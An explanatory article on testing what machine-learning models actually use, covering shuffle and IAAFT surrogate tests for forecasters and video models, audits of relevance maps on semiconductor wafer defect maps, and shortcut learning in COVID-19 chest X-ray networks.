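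A method called IAAFT (iterative amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform) also restores the original values. *Possible fractal nature of accretion flows in MAD and SANE simulations* (2026) describes the method and applies it to simulated gas flows around black holes. IAAFT starts with a phase-randomised series and replaces its lowest value with the lowest original value, its second lowest with the second lowest original value, and so on. This disturbs the spectrum, so the next step restores the original wave strengths while keeping the new phases. Both steps are then repeated. The study uses 39 surrogates of each series. If the original were another surrogate, it would have the highest or lowest score of the 40 with probability 2/40, which gives a two-sided test at the 5% level.

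As *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) explains, a full shuffle tests whether the values are independent draws from one distribution. That hypothesis is as implausible for electricity use as it was for ocean temperatures. IAAFT surrogates test whether the set of values and the linear correlations between time steps are enough to explain a result. Rejecting this second hypothesis is much more informative.

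### Forecasting from scrambled histories

Transformers, networks that compare all the positions in a sequence with one another, became popular for long-range forecasting around 2021. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with a single-layer linear model. It also scrambled the history given to each model, using one data set of daily exchange rates and another, ETTh1, of hourly measurements from electrical equipment. The table gives the resulting increase in mean squared error, averaged over forecasts of 96 to 720 steps.

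| Model | Exchange rates, full shuffle | Exchange rates, halves exchanged | ETTh1, full shuffle | ETTh1, halves exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27% | 47% | 81% | 5% |
| FEDformer | −0.1% | 0.2% | 73% | 3% |
| Autoformer | 0.1% | 1% | 57% | 0.5% |
| Informer | 2% | 0.2% | −0.1% | −0.2% |

(The original paper prints Informer's averages under the wrong data sets, as its individual results show.)

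The three transformers forecast exchange rates about as well from shuffled histories as from ordered ones, but shuffling raised the linear model's error at 96 days from 0.080 to 0.133, so order does matter here. Repeating the last known rate gave an error of 0.081, compared with 0.148 for FEDformer, 0.197 for Autoformer and 0.847 for Informer. The latest rate was evidently the most useful part of the history, and the transformers used it so poorly that shuffling did little harm to their forecasts.

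On ETTh1, two of the three transformers lost a lot of accuracy under a full shuffle, so not all transformers ignore order. Swapping the two halves of the input did little harm to any model, probably for the same reason as in the factory example. The study's default histories were 96 hours for the transformers and 336 for the linear model, so each half was a whole number of days and the daily cycle stayed aligned.

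Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, ran a similar test on three forecasters built around pretrained language models. They compared each with simpler versions that either omitted the language model or replaced it with a small component. On ETTh1, a full shuffle raised the forecasters' errors by 50% to 62% and the simpler versions' errors by 50% to 69%. Order clearly affected accuracy, but the language models did not make the forecasters more sensitive to it. The results were less consistent on weekly influenza data, where shuffling raised the error of one forecaster, Time-LLM, by 99% and those of its simpler versions by 73% to 77%.

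Shuffling raised errors by half or more in this experiment, but barely changed the gap between the models with and without a language model. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) misreports the experiment as showing that shuffling "barely changes predictions", and the introduction to the original paper makes much the same claim. This second result, the stable gap, also depends on the type of model. *From Images to Signals* (2025) applied the same alterations to large vision models, which process a series as a picture, and found them more vulnerable than their simplified versions.

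### Current time-series models

Newer forecasters are often foundation models, which learn from a huge collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. In *The Spectrum Is Not Enough*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested two of them, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, with IAAFT surrogates. They made surrogates of whole series, including the values to be forecast. This differs from scrambling only the history and scoring the forecast against the real future. Order is still useful for forecasting a surrogate, but almost only through linear correlations.

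On hourly electricity use, Chronos-Bolt with 512 hours of history had a median squared error 77% lower than a linear regression on the last 12 hours. Most of this gain (66%) remained on the surrogates. Compared with a linear regression on the same 512 hours, Chronos-Bolt's error was 9% lower on the real series and 9% higher on the surrogates. For road traffic, both differences were 11%. Chronos-2 also lost its advantage over linear regression on the surrogates. Both models therefore used some structure that the spectrum does not contain, but this structure accounted for only a small part of their gain from a long history. The tests used only eight series from each data set.

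Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, tested systems that answer written questions about a series. One of them, TimeOmni-1, had a scaled forecast error of 1.74 with the intact history and 1.93 with a shuffled one. Replacing every value with the history's mean lowered the error to 1.32, while substituting another example's history raised it to 26.8. The system needed the general level of the series, but the details of the history made its forecasts worse. The shuffle alone would have suggested a modest but useful reliance on order.

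When the researchers removed the series altogether, another system, ChatTS, still scored about 59% on questions about patterns, but 30% of its answers changed. Altering a series can also change the correct answer. If a question asks which of two peaks came first, a model that processes the shuffled series properly may give a new answer, which counts as wrong under the original answer key. The researchers therefore recalculated the answers to questions comparing two series.

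### What the task needs and what the model uses

An unchanged score can mean that the questions can be answered without knowing the order, or that the model doesn't use it. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the first possibility. Its 2,023 questions are about videos that train people to care for someone with dementia, where order can matter a lot. For example, a person who pushes a carer's hand away just after a sudden touch was probably startled, while the same push without a trigger may be a sign of pain.

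They tested GPT-4o, their reference model, on every question with no frames, one frame, all the frames shuffled, and all the frames in order. The model passed a condition only if it answered correctly in all five runs, and they labeled each question with the least information the model needed to pass. They had written 77.7% of the questions to require ordered frames, but only 34.8% did. About half needed no video, mostly because the question writers worked from text descriptions of the clips.

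The 34.8% is probably still too high, because a question can count as requiring order by chance. Suppose GPT-4o answers a question correctly in 90% of runs, whether or not the frames are in order. If the runs are independent, it passes a condition with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that it fails with shuffled frames and passes with ordered ones is then 0.41 × 0.59, or 24%. The test may also miss questions that do require order, because a capable model might work out the correct order of shuffled frames from what they show.

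In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy across 51 video benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. Models kept more than 90% on six of 15 benchmarks that their creators described as tests of temporal reasoning.

Comparing several models on the same task helps separate the two explanations. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) shuffled the time steps in recordings from pregnant women and scored models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model fell only from 0.833 to 0.816, while a convolutional network fell from 0.824 to 0.675. The first result shows that a model can score 0.816 from the values without their order, so the much larger drop mainly reflects how the convolutional network works.

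When a task needs order and a model uses it, shuffling doesn't show how the model obtains that order. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, studied two families of video models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL. Shuffling the frames lowered their scores on one benchmark by similar amounts, 17 and 15 points respectively. Besides the frames, transformers receive a positional encoding, which marks each frame's place in the sequence. Rahman reversed the frames but left the positional encoding in its original order, then asked the models which way things were moving. The larger Molmo2 model gave the answer for the original direction 67% of the time and for the reversed direction 8% of the time. The larger Qwen3-VL model gave them 5% and 65% of the time. Molmo2 was therefore relying on the positional encoding, while Qwen3-VL was relying on the order of the frames themselves.

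### When a score should stay the same

Some questions have the same answer whatever the order of the time steps, such as a patient's highest temperature or whether a car appears in a video. *Moment-Video* (2026) includes questions about whether a brief event is visible. Shuffling the frames barely changed one model's accuracy on these questions (28.9% before, 29.6% after), but its accuracy on counting repeated events fell from 21.4% to 11.0%. Removing the frames that showed the event reduced accuracy on the visibility questions, so the model was using the video to answer them, and it didn't need the frame order to do so.

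A forecaster may also use distant history mainly to identify what kind of series it is forecasting. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) found that two foundation models, Moirai2 and TimerXL, benefited from extra history even when a gap separated it from the recent values. Shuffling that distant history might barely harm the forecasts, because its typical level and spread would stay the same.

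To interpret an unchanged score, a researcher needs a positive control, a task on which losing the order must reduce accuracy. One source is the series that Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, generated from known rules. In one of them, each value is a fraction $\beta$ of the previous value plus random noise with a variance of 1:

$$y_t = \beta y_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

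With $\beta = 0.98$, the best forecast one step ahead is 0.98 times the last value, and its squared error averages 1. Always forecasting the long-run mean gives an average squared error of $1/(1-0.98^2)$, or about 25. A model that forecasts the intact series well should therefore do much worse after a shuffle. With $\beta = 0$, the values are independent, so a shuffle should make no difference, and this case serves as a negative control. At 200 steps ahead, the last value is almost useless even when $\beta$ is 0.98, so a shuffle should again leave the score almost unchanged.

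Another of their series climbs steadily until it reaches a threshold and then drops to zero. A researcher could use it to test a classifier's sensitivity to direction by labelling each series "forward" and its reversed copy "backward". The two classes have identical values, lag-one correlations and power spectra, so a classifier can exceed 50% accuracy only by using direction. Shuffling all the time steps in each series, with a new random order each time, should bring accuracy back to 50%.

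A shuffling control is useful only if the model can do the intact task. Jander and colleagues found that one foundation model, TimesFM-2.5, failed on the climbing series, so shuffling would barely lower its accuracy. Good results on other benchmarks don't guarantee success on a control either. *IsoVRBench* (2026) gave nine video-rating models a task designed to isolate frame order, and their rankings on five existing benchmarks did not predict their performance on it.

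Researchers sometimes build a control by filtering an existing set of questions. *TOC-Bench* (2026) removes every question that a model answers correctly with both ordered and shuffled frames. If that model answered a remaining question correctly with ordered frames, it must have answered it incorrectly with shuffled ones. Its loss of accuracy therefore results partly from the filter, so a fair test of the benchmark needs a different model.

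## Applying both checks to one problem: defects on semiconductor wafers

In 2026, some researchers ran a shuffle test and others audited relevance maps, both using WM-811K, a public collection of semiconductor wafer maps. Wafers suit both checks because their defect patterns are simple. For example, a scratch is a line, and some faults at the rim form a ring. But no network went through both checks, so the results can't simply be combined.

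### The wafer maps and their labels

A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many identical chips, called dies. A wafer map is a grid in which 0 marks the background, 1 a working die and 2 a failed die. *WM-Graph* (Yang, Zeng and Wang, 2024) reports that one common map size in the collection is 27 × 25 cells, with 518 dies. Factories process wafers in batches called lots, normally of 25.

The collection has 811,457 maps, of which experts labelled 172,950. Of the labelled maps, 147,431 are marked "None", which means they show no systematic pattern, though the wafers can still contain failed dies. Choi, Im and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Robust Wafer Map Defect Classification via CNN-ESN Hybrid Architecture*, follow the usual practice of dropping the "None" maps, because a network that always answered "None" would be right on 85% of the labelled maps. That leaves 25,519 maps in eight classes.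 Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield*, summarise the likely causes of each pattern as follows.

| Class | Pattern of failed dies | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Center | Cluster in the middle | Irregular radio-frequency power or liquid flow |
| Donut | Ring with an open middle | Residue left after cleaning |
| Edge-Loc | Arc along part of the rim | Uneven heating, valve impurities |
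| Edge-Ring | The whole rim | Faulty temperature control |
| Loc | Cluster away from the rim | Vacuum leaks, poor pumping, vibration |
| Scratch | Connected line | Damage from robots, handling or polishing |
| Random | Scattered | Abnormal vacuum, gas or fluid release |
| Near-full | Nearly everywhere | Ruptured protective coating |

Some labels are debatable. Yang and colleagues show six consecutive wafers from one lot with visibly related patterns, yet the class definitions would split them between Loc, Donut and possibly Center. *Zero-Shot Multi-Class Wafer Map Classification with Rule-Ordered Prompts for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) shows a "Scratch" so short and close to the rim that Edge or Loc would be just as reasonable a label. Even a perfect network would therefore disagree with some labels.

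The collection also has no outlines of the defects, as *Deep learning driven silicon wafer defect segmentation and classification* points out, so researchers have to use the failed dies themselves as the physical reference or derive a region from the class definition, such as the outermost band for Edge-Ring.

### The shuffle experiment

Tolani (2026), in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, measured how well networks could classify the eight defects as information about the failed dies was gradually restored. Tolani first checked the data for leaks between training and testing. The split supplied with the collection kept each lot entirely in the training set or the test set, but 92 identical maps still appeared in both. Three pairs of identical maps also had conflicting labels, and removing these left 25,513 maps. Tolani then grouped the wafers by lot, merged any groups that shared an identical map,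 and kept each of the resulting 7,952 groups together when splitting the data.

Every wafer appeared in four versions:

- Layout only: every failed die becomes a working one, leaving just the shape and size of the grid of dies.
- Shuffled across the wafer: the number of failures stays the same, but they land on random dies.
- Shuffled within rings: the failures move only within eight concentric bands of equal width, so each band keeps its number of failures.
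- Intact: the original map.

All the networks had the same convolutional design, with a final stage that could use position. Tolani trained nine on each version, one for each combination of three divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights, for 36 in total. Tolani then tested each network on the version it had been trained on.

The main score was macro-F1. For one class, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of the network's answers of that class that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of that class's wafers that it finds):

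$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the eight classes, so the 149 Near-full wafers count as much as the thousands of Edge-Ring ones. Suppose a classifier ignores the map and guesses each class at random, as often as it occurs. For a class with frequency $p$, precision and recall are both $p$, so F1 is also $p$. The eight frequencies add up to 1, so the macro-F1 is 1/8, or 0.125.

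| Version | Macro-F1 | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 0.383 | 0.366–0.399 | 55.2% |
| Shuffled across the wafer | 0.580 | 0.567–0.593 | 63.6% |
| Shuffled within rings | 0.744 | 0.734–0.753 | 79.3% |
| Intact | 0.856 | 0.848–0.864 | 89.5% |

The order was the same for all three sets of starting weights. The network therefore gained something from the number of failures, more from their distance from the centre, and still more from their exact positions.

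### What each class needed

The table shows which classes those gains came from, listing them by how much the exact positions added to their F1 scores.

| Class | Layout only | Shuffled across the wafer | Shuffled within rings | Intact | Gain from exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.207 | 0.276 | 0.348 | 0.699 | +0.351 |
| Loc | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.766 | +0.193 |
| Edge-Loc | 0.344 | 0.462 | 0.706 | 0.851 | +0.145 |
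| Random | 0.287 | 0.602 | 0.754 | 0.893 | +0.139 |
| Donut | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.773 | 0.825 | +0.052 |
| Center | 0.723 | 0.710 | 0.917 | 0.955 | +0.038 |
| Edge-Ring | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.972 | +0.029 |
| Near-full | 0.051 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.889 | −0.049 |

Scratch gives the clearest result. Its score reached only 0.348 when the input preserved the number of failures in each ring but not their positions, and it doubled to 0.699 when the exact positions were restored. A scratch is a line, and shuffling within rings breaks it up. Donut improved mostly when the ring counts were restored, as expected, because distance from the centre defines that pattern.

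Near-full, by contrast, scored higher when shuffled (0.948) than intact (0.889). The number of failures almost defines this class, and 14 of its wafers had no working dies, so shuffling couldn't change them. Tolani suggests that shuffling evened out noise and made the class easier to recognise. Or the networks trained on intact maps may have learned the simple rule less well because they had many spatial patterns to fit. But the difference involves few wafers. If missed wafers and false alarms were equally common, 0.948 would correspond to about 15 mistakes and 0.889 to about 33.

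Near-full, though rare, also has a large effect on the overall result. Tolani reports that the number of failures gave the biggest gain in macro-F1 (0.197), ahead of the rings (0.164) and exact positions (0.112). More than half of the 0.197 came from Near-full alone. Averaged over the other seven classes, the rings gave the biggest gain (0.189), followed by exact positions (0.135) and the number of failures (0.098). Plain accuracy gives this same order.

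The score for Random fell from 0.893 to 0.602, even though shuffling scattered failures only produces more scattered failures. This is probably because shuffled wafers from other classes, such as Loc and Donut, look like Random ones, so the network can no longer tell them apart. How much a class's score drops under a shuffle therefore depends on what separates it from the other classes as well as on its own pattern.

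Shuffling dies within rings of equal width also disturbs some parts of the wafer more than others. The innermost of eight rings covers 1/64 of the disc and the outermost 15/64, or about 8 and 121 dies on a wafer with 518. Failures near the centre therefore stay close to where they were, while an arc of failures at the rim can spread all the way round. This may partly explain why Center lost so little under this shuffle and Edge-Loc lost more.

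### The layout shortcut

The layout-only maps contain no information about failures, yet networks trained on them scored 0.383, three times the guesser's score. On the Edge-Ring class, they scored 0.900. Edge-Ring makes up about two-fifths of the defect maps, but a classifier that labeled every wafer Edge-Ring would score only about 0.57 on that class.

Tolani's proposed explanation is that some layouts are prone to particular defects. Different products have different grids of dies, so if one product often had faults at the rim, a network could predict Edge-Ring by recognising that product's grid. The image format made this easy because small maps were padded to 160 × 160 pixels rather than enlarged, which preserved differences in the number of dies across the wafer. Keeping lots together when splitting the data doesn't remove this clue, since many lots share a layout. Tolani deliberately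 left the same layouts in the training and test data to measure its effect.

The layout is therefore a shortcut. It could be truly linked to the defects in that factory and still be useless for a new product. A researcher could measure how much the layout inflates the intact score by repeating the experiment with whole layouts held back for testing.

The networks trained on intact maps had better evidence available, so they may have ignored the layout instead of using it as a shortcut. Because Tolani trained new networks for each version, the scores describe the data, not what any one trained network relies on. The rise in the score for Scratch from 0.348 to 0.699 shows that exact positions are valuable for recognising scratches in this collection.

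Trained networks can differ widely in accuracy on the same noisy data. Choi and colleagues trained two networks on clean wafer maps and added noise only at test time. At one noise level, a standard convolutional network was 77.6% accurate and their hybrid design was 87.3% accurate, although their accuracies differed by only 0.6 points on clean maps.

Tolani also made one shuffled copy of each wafer and reused it throughout training. Shuffling again at every pass would have given the networks more varied training data, which might have raised the shuffled scores a little.

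### The audit of relevance maps

Wafer researchers often judge relevance maps by eye. In *Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model*, for example, Grad-CAM maps tended to centre on the defect when the network was right and on noise or edges when it was wrong. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested whether such maps identify the pixels that affect the network's predictions.

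They trained each of four designs three times. Two were convolutional networks, ResNet18 with an added attention module and DenseNet121. The other two were transformers. Swin-Tiny keeps a shrinking grid of features, much as a convolutional network does, while ViT-Tiny compares all parts of the image with one another in every layer. They used Grad-CAM for the first three designs and attention rollout for ViT-Tiny.

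ViT-Tiny divides the image into 256 patches and adds one extra position, the classification token, from which it reads its answer. Each layer $\ell$ has an attention matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, averaged over its parallel parts, which records how much each position draws on every other. Attention rollout mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$, which represents what each position carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results over all 12 layers:

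$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(12)}\hat{A}^{(11)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The row of $R$ that belongs to the classification token gives one score per patch.

To test faithfulness, the researchers set pixels to zero, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the network's original answer. The deletion score is the area under that probability curve. A low deletion score means the probability fell early, so pixels the network needed were ranked near the top of the map. They repeated the test with pixels in random order, and separately calculated the rank correlation between each map and the positions of the failed dies.

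| Network and method | Macro-F1 | Deletion score | Deletion score, random order | Correlation with failed dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.849 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.04 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.853 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.02 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.792 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.04 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.747 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.32 |

(The deletion scores come from one training run per design, and the other figures average three.)

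Grad-CAM did about as well as deleting pixels at random, and its maps gave almost no information about where the defects were. ResNet18's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes. Attention rollout did better on both measures, although its correlation of 0.32 is still modest. Its highlights fell on the cluster in Center and Loc wafers and followed the rim in Edge-Ring wafers, but were scattered for Donut. The ranking stayed the same on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy doesn't explain its better maps.

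Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to how directly each method uses the network's internal workings, but Grad-CAM's coarse resolution may be a simpler explanation for much of it. On a 64 × 64-pixel image, Swin-Tiny's last grid is 2 × 2, so each Grad-CAM score covers a quarter of the image. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 in their standard forms also shrink an image 32-fold along each side, which would leave the same grid. A Center defect sits where the four quarters meet, and an Edge-Ring passes through all of them equally, so even a perfect Grad-CAM map couldn't show either one.

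The researchers also tried Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, which has a finer grid, and its deletion score of 0.492 was again no better than random. But the example map they show is blank, probably because ViT-Tiny predicts from the classification token alone, so the patches in the last layer don't affect the output and their gradients are zero. If so, the test doesn't rule out the coarse grid as the cause.

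A third method, RISE, shows that the networks did depend on particular pixels. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives high scores to the parts that tend to be visible when the network answers confidently. Its deletion scores were between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks, far better than those of the other two methods. RISE probably has some advantage in the deletion test because both hide pixels by setting them to zero.

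The scores also depend on the replacement value. Blurring the pixels instead of zeroing them raised attention rollout's score from 0.221 to 0.693 and made ResNet18's Grad-CAM the best of the four, at 0.559. Neither replacement is ideal for a wafer. Zero means background, so zeroing a failed die puts background where a chip should be, and blurring produces values that no real wafer map contains.

A good match with the defect does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs with outlined defects. ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped these defects best (0.244, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for the others) but had the worst deletion score.

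### Can the two studies be combined?

The shuffle experiment's score on intact inputs (0.856) is close to the audit's scores for its two convolutional networks (0.849 and 0.853), but the similarity means little because the studies used different tasks.

| | Tolani | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Eight defects | Eight defects and "None" |
| Labelled maps | 25,513 | 172,950 |
| Kept apart in training and testing | Lots and identical maps | Lots only |
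| Image | 160 × 160, small wafers padded | 64 × 64, all wafers resized |
| Rotated and flipped copies in training | No | Yes |
| Wafers scored | Every wafer once | 198 per training run, 22 from each class |

Resizing every wafer to 64 × 64 removes much of the information about how many dies it had, so the audit's networks had less opportunity to use the layout shortcut. Some of that information may remain, because shrinking different grids to one size leaves different jagged edges. Attention rollout often highlighted spots along the wafer's boundary, whatever the class. Jia and colleagues think ViT-Tiny was responding to the border between the wafer and the background. Responding to the border would be harmless if it were the same for every class, but Tolani's layout result suggests it may carry information about the label.

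To combine the checks properly, a researcher would run both on the same trained network. The first check would produce a relevance map, using a method that has passed a known-answer test. The second would shuffle the failed dies at test time without changing the layout. Together, the checks have four possible outcomes.

| Map and shuffle | Simplest reading | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
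| On the defect, accuracy lost | The network uses the defect's position or shape | The map highlights failed dies whatever the network learned; shuffled wafers look too strange | Repair the defect, then repair as many failed dies elsewhere; move the defect |
| On the defect, accuracy kept | The network uses the number of failures | The shuffle left the useful structure in place; the design ignores arrangement | Change the number of failures but keep the pattern; use a stronger shuffle; shuffle inputs to an untrained copy |
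| Off the defect, accuracy lost | The network uses some other spatial feature | The attribution method failed; the reference region is too small; shuffled wafers look too strange | Repair the defect: if the answer changes, the map missed something |
| Off the defect, accuracy kept | The network uses a shortcut such as the layout | The map is an artefact and the network counts failures | Remove all failures; transplant the defect to another layout |

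Taken together, the wafer studies look most like the third row of the table, since Grad-CAM missed the defects and shuffling lowered accuracy. For the audit's networks, the RISE results suggest that Grad-CAM most likely failed as an attribution method. But those networks haven't been tested on shuffled inputs, so their place in the table is a guess.

### Masking the defect

Masking tests whether a highlighted region matters by removing it. *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a network that finds harbour seals in aerial photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. With one attribution method, 68% of the medium- and high-scoring pixels fell inside the boxes people had drawn around seals. The researchers then altered the seals in 76 test images. Masking the seals removed 97% of the detections, replacing them with noise removed 80%, and blurring them removed only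 21%.

They conclude that the network relies on the seals' outlines and not on the surrounding ice, but they warn that the unnatural look of the edits may also have affected its output. Masking an equal area of ice beside each seal would help separate the two effects.

Wafer maps allow a cleaner edit, because changing a failed die to a working one produces a map that a factory could have recorded. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct class for an Edge-Ring wafer. Changing 20 failed dies at the rim to working ones lowers this to 0.40, while changing 20 scattered failures elsewhere lowers it only to 0.93. Both edits remove the same number of failures, so the difference must come from where the failures were.

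A network trained only on the eight defect classes can't classify a fully repaired wafer correctly, because "None" isn't one of its outputs. The researcher should either include that class in training or repair only part of the pattern.

### Moving the defect

A transplant keeps the defect and changes its surroundings or position. The researcher has to work out the correct label before moving anything, because the classes depend on both position and shape, as *Wafer map failure pattern classification using geometric transformation-invariant convolutional neural network* explains. An arc at the rim is still Edge-Loc after a quarter turn around the wafer, but becomes Loc if it is moved well inside. A Loc cluster becomes Center in the middle of the wafer, and a scratch should remain a scratch almost anywhere. A network that has learned these definitions should change its answer only when the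 correct label changes.

Even the effect of rotation needs to be checked. Kim and colleagues left rotated copies out of their training data because earlier work had found that rotation destroyed the distinction between Edge-Loc and Edge-Ring defects. Redrawing a coarse grid at an angle can distort the rim, which may explain this surprising result, since turning a disc about its centre shouldn't turn an arc into a ring.

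Moving a defect to a different layout tests the shortcut directly. Suppose a researcher takes 200 clear Edge-Loc patterns and copies each onto two wafers labelled "None", after repairing any failures already on those wafers. One wafer has the same layout as the original, and the other has a layout that appeared mostly with Center defects in training. The pattern keeps its relative position and covers the same fraction of dies. If the network answers Edge-Loc for 180 of the first set and 130 of the second, the change of layout has reduced the rate of Edge-Loc answers by 25 percentage points. The first set shows how much the copying itself affects the network's answers.

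An engineer who doesn't know the network's answers should label a sample of the altered wafers, because a pattern redrawn on larger dies can lose its shape. A thin scratch that crossed 12 small dies might cross only four large ones, and the engineer could reasonably label four failed dies in a row as Loc.

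## What passing says about unfamiliar problems

Suppose the rainfall network passes both checks. More of its relevance falls in the Niño3.4 region than would by chance or in untrained copies, and its accuracy drops to 50% when the forecaster shuffles the maps. She now wants to use it for winters in the 2060s, when the whole ocean will probably be warmer, or for a coast in another country. The argument is that El Niño is a real physical process and the network uses it, so the forecasts should stay good wherever El Niño affects rainfall.

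This argument depends on three unstated premises. The network must have learned the right relation between the region and the rainfall, that relation must still hold in the new setting, and the new inputs must stay within the range the network can handle.

A network can use the right region in the wrong way. Suppose rainfall really depends on how much warmer the equatorial Pacific is than the rest of the tropical ocean. If the rest of that ocean hardly varied during the training years, a network that uses only the equatorial Pacific's temperature will forecast those years just as well. It will also pass both checks, because its forecasts depend on the Niño3.4 region and get worse when shuffling moves the warm values out of it. But if the whole tropical ocean later warms by 1.5°C, the network will treat an ordinary year as a strong El Niño and predict a wet winter.

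A network that had learned the temperature difference would avoid this mistake, but it would still fail if the storms that El Niño sends towards the coast began to pass farther north. A network can also fail when an input falls outside the training range, even if nothing else has changed. If the training data contain no anomaly above 2.5°C and the network's output levels off there, it will underestimate how wet the winter will be after an autumn with an anomaly of 3.5°C.

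### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they learned. Like the earlier groups, they took their COVID and non-COVID images from different sources. The COVID images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and the others from a collection of 112,120 at one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would separate the two groups of patients perfectly. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

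The relevance maps came from a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. But they also frequently highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is left or right. Sometimes they highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In one COVID patient's X-ray, only the diaphragm stood out. A researcher who saw only a few of the maps that highlighted the lungs could have concluded that the networks detected disease.

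The maps gave good reason to suspect that the network relied on the markers, but attribution methods can highlight a conspicuous feature whether or not the network has learned to use it, as they did with the watermarks on cats and dogs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between a COVID image and a non-COVID image. This raised the non-COVID image's log odds of COVID by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the COVID image's log odds by 5.63. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the COVID image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the non-COVID image's score more than the marker swap did.

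They also moved one patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where shoulders tend to appear in the COVID collection, and this again raised the predicted odds of COVID more than nearly all the random patches did. These edits show that the networks responded to the markers and the shoulders. They don't measure how much the networks' accuracy depended on those features, since each result comes from one or two images.

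The Spanish X-rays better showed the scale of the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models dropped as much, and the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID.

Shortcuts may explain even some of the performance that remained when the networks were tested on images from Spain. Patients' positioning differed between the COVID and non-COVID images in a similar way in both data sets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either could help to predict COVID if it were associated with the disease in both places. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID. This is plausible, but the tests of sex and beam direction don't show whether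 the COVID networks used those cues, so the size of that minority is unknown.

### Why reliability and faithfulness are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use the X-ray study as the first of three cases in a more general argument. They argue that an explanation of a model doesn't necessarily describe the phenomenon the model predicts, no matter how reliable the model or how faithful the explanation. Scientists often infer that it does. Researchers judge reliability by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses any information about the mechanism that produces the outcomes.

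In the X-ray case, a map that highlighted a marker could be just as faithful to the model as one that highlighted the lungs. The researchers knew that relying on the marker was a mistake because they knew what radiologists examine and where the images came from. Testing the model on images from new hospitals then exposed the mistake.

The next case is a shortcut that holds in every population anyone can test. Suppose that sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones. A network that uses posture and a network that uses the lungs will then give the same answers on every available image, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. Adding another hospital helps only if posture doesn't always match disease there. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy person would be enough to tell the networks apart. If no such patient ever turns up, researchers have to create the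 case using knowledge that didn't come from the model. They could edit signs of disease into an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.

In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. For example, one computer program could add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ in turn, while another calculates $n(n+1)/2$. They always give the same answer, but a faithful explanation of one would be a false description of the other. If nature works like the first program, a scientist whose model works like the second would have perfect predictions and a perfect explanation of the model, but would still be wrong about nature. A scientist whose model works like the first would be right only by luck, because the evidence would support both models equally well.

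This last case matters more to a climatologist than to the rainfall forecaster. If the climatologist's network matched nature on every input, its forecasts for the 2060s would be correct regardless of how it produced them. Oh and Jin make a similar concession about reliabilism, the view that a good record of predictions can justify believing a model's outputs. They accept it for predictions and reject it only for claims about mechanism.

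But a record of predictions covers only the conditions it was collected under, and an unfamiliar problem has no record yet. The forecaster is in much the same position as the doctors whose patients' posture always matches their disease. Two networks with identical scores on every year so far could make completely different predictions for the 2060s.

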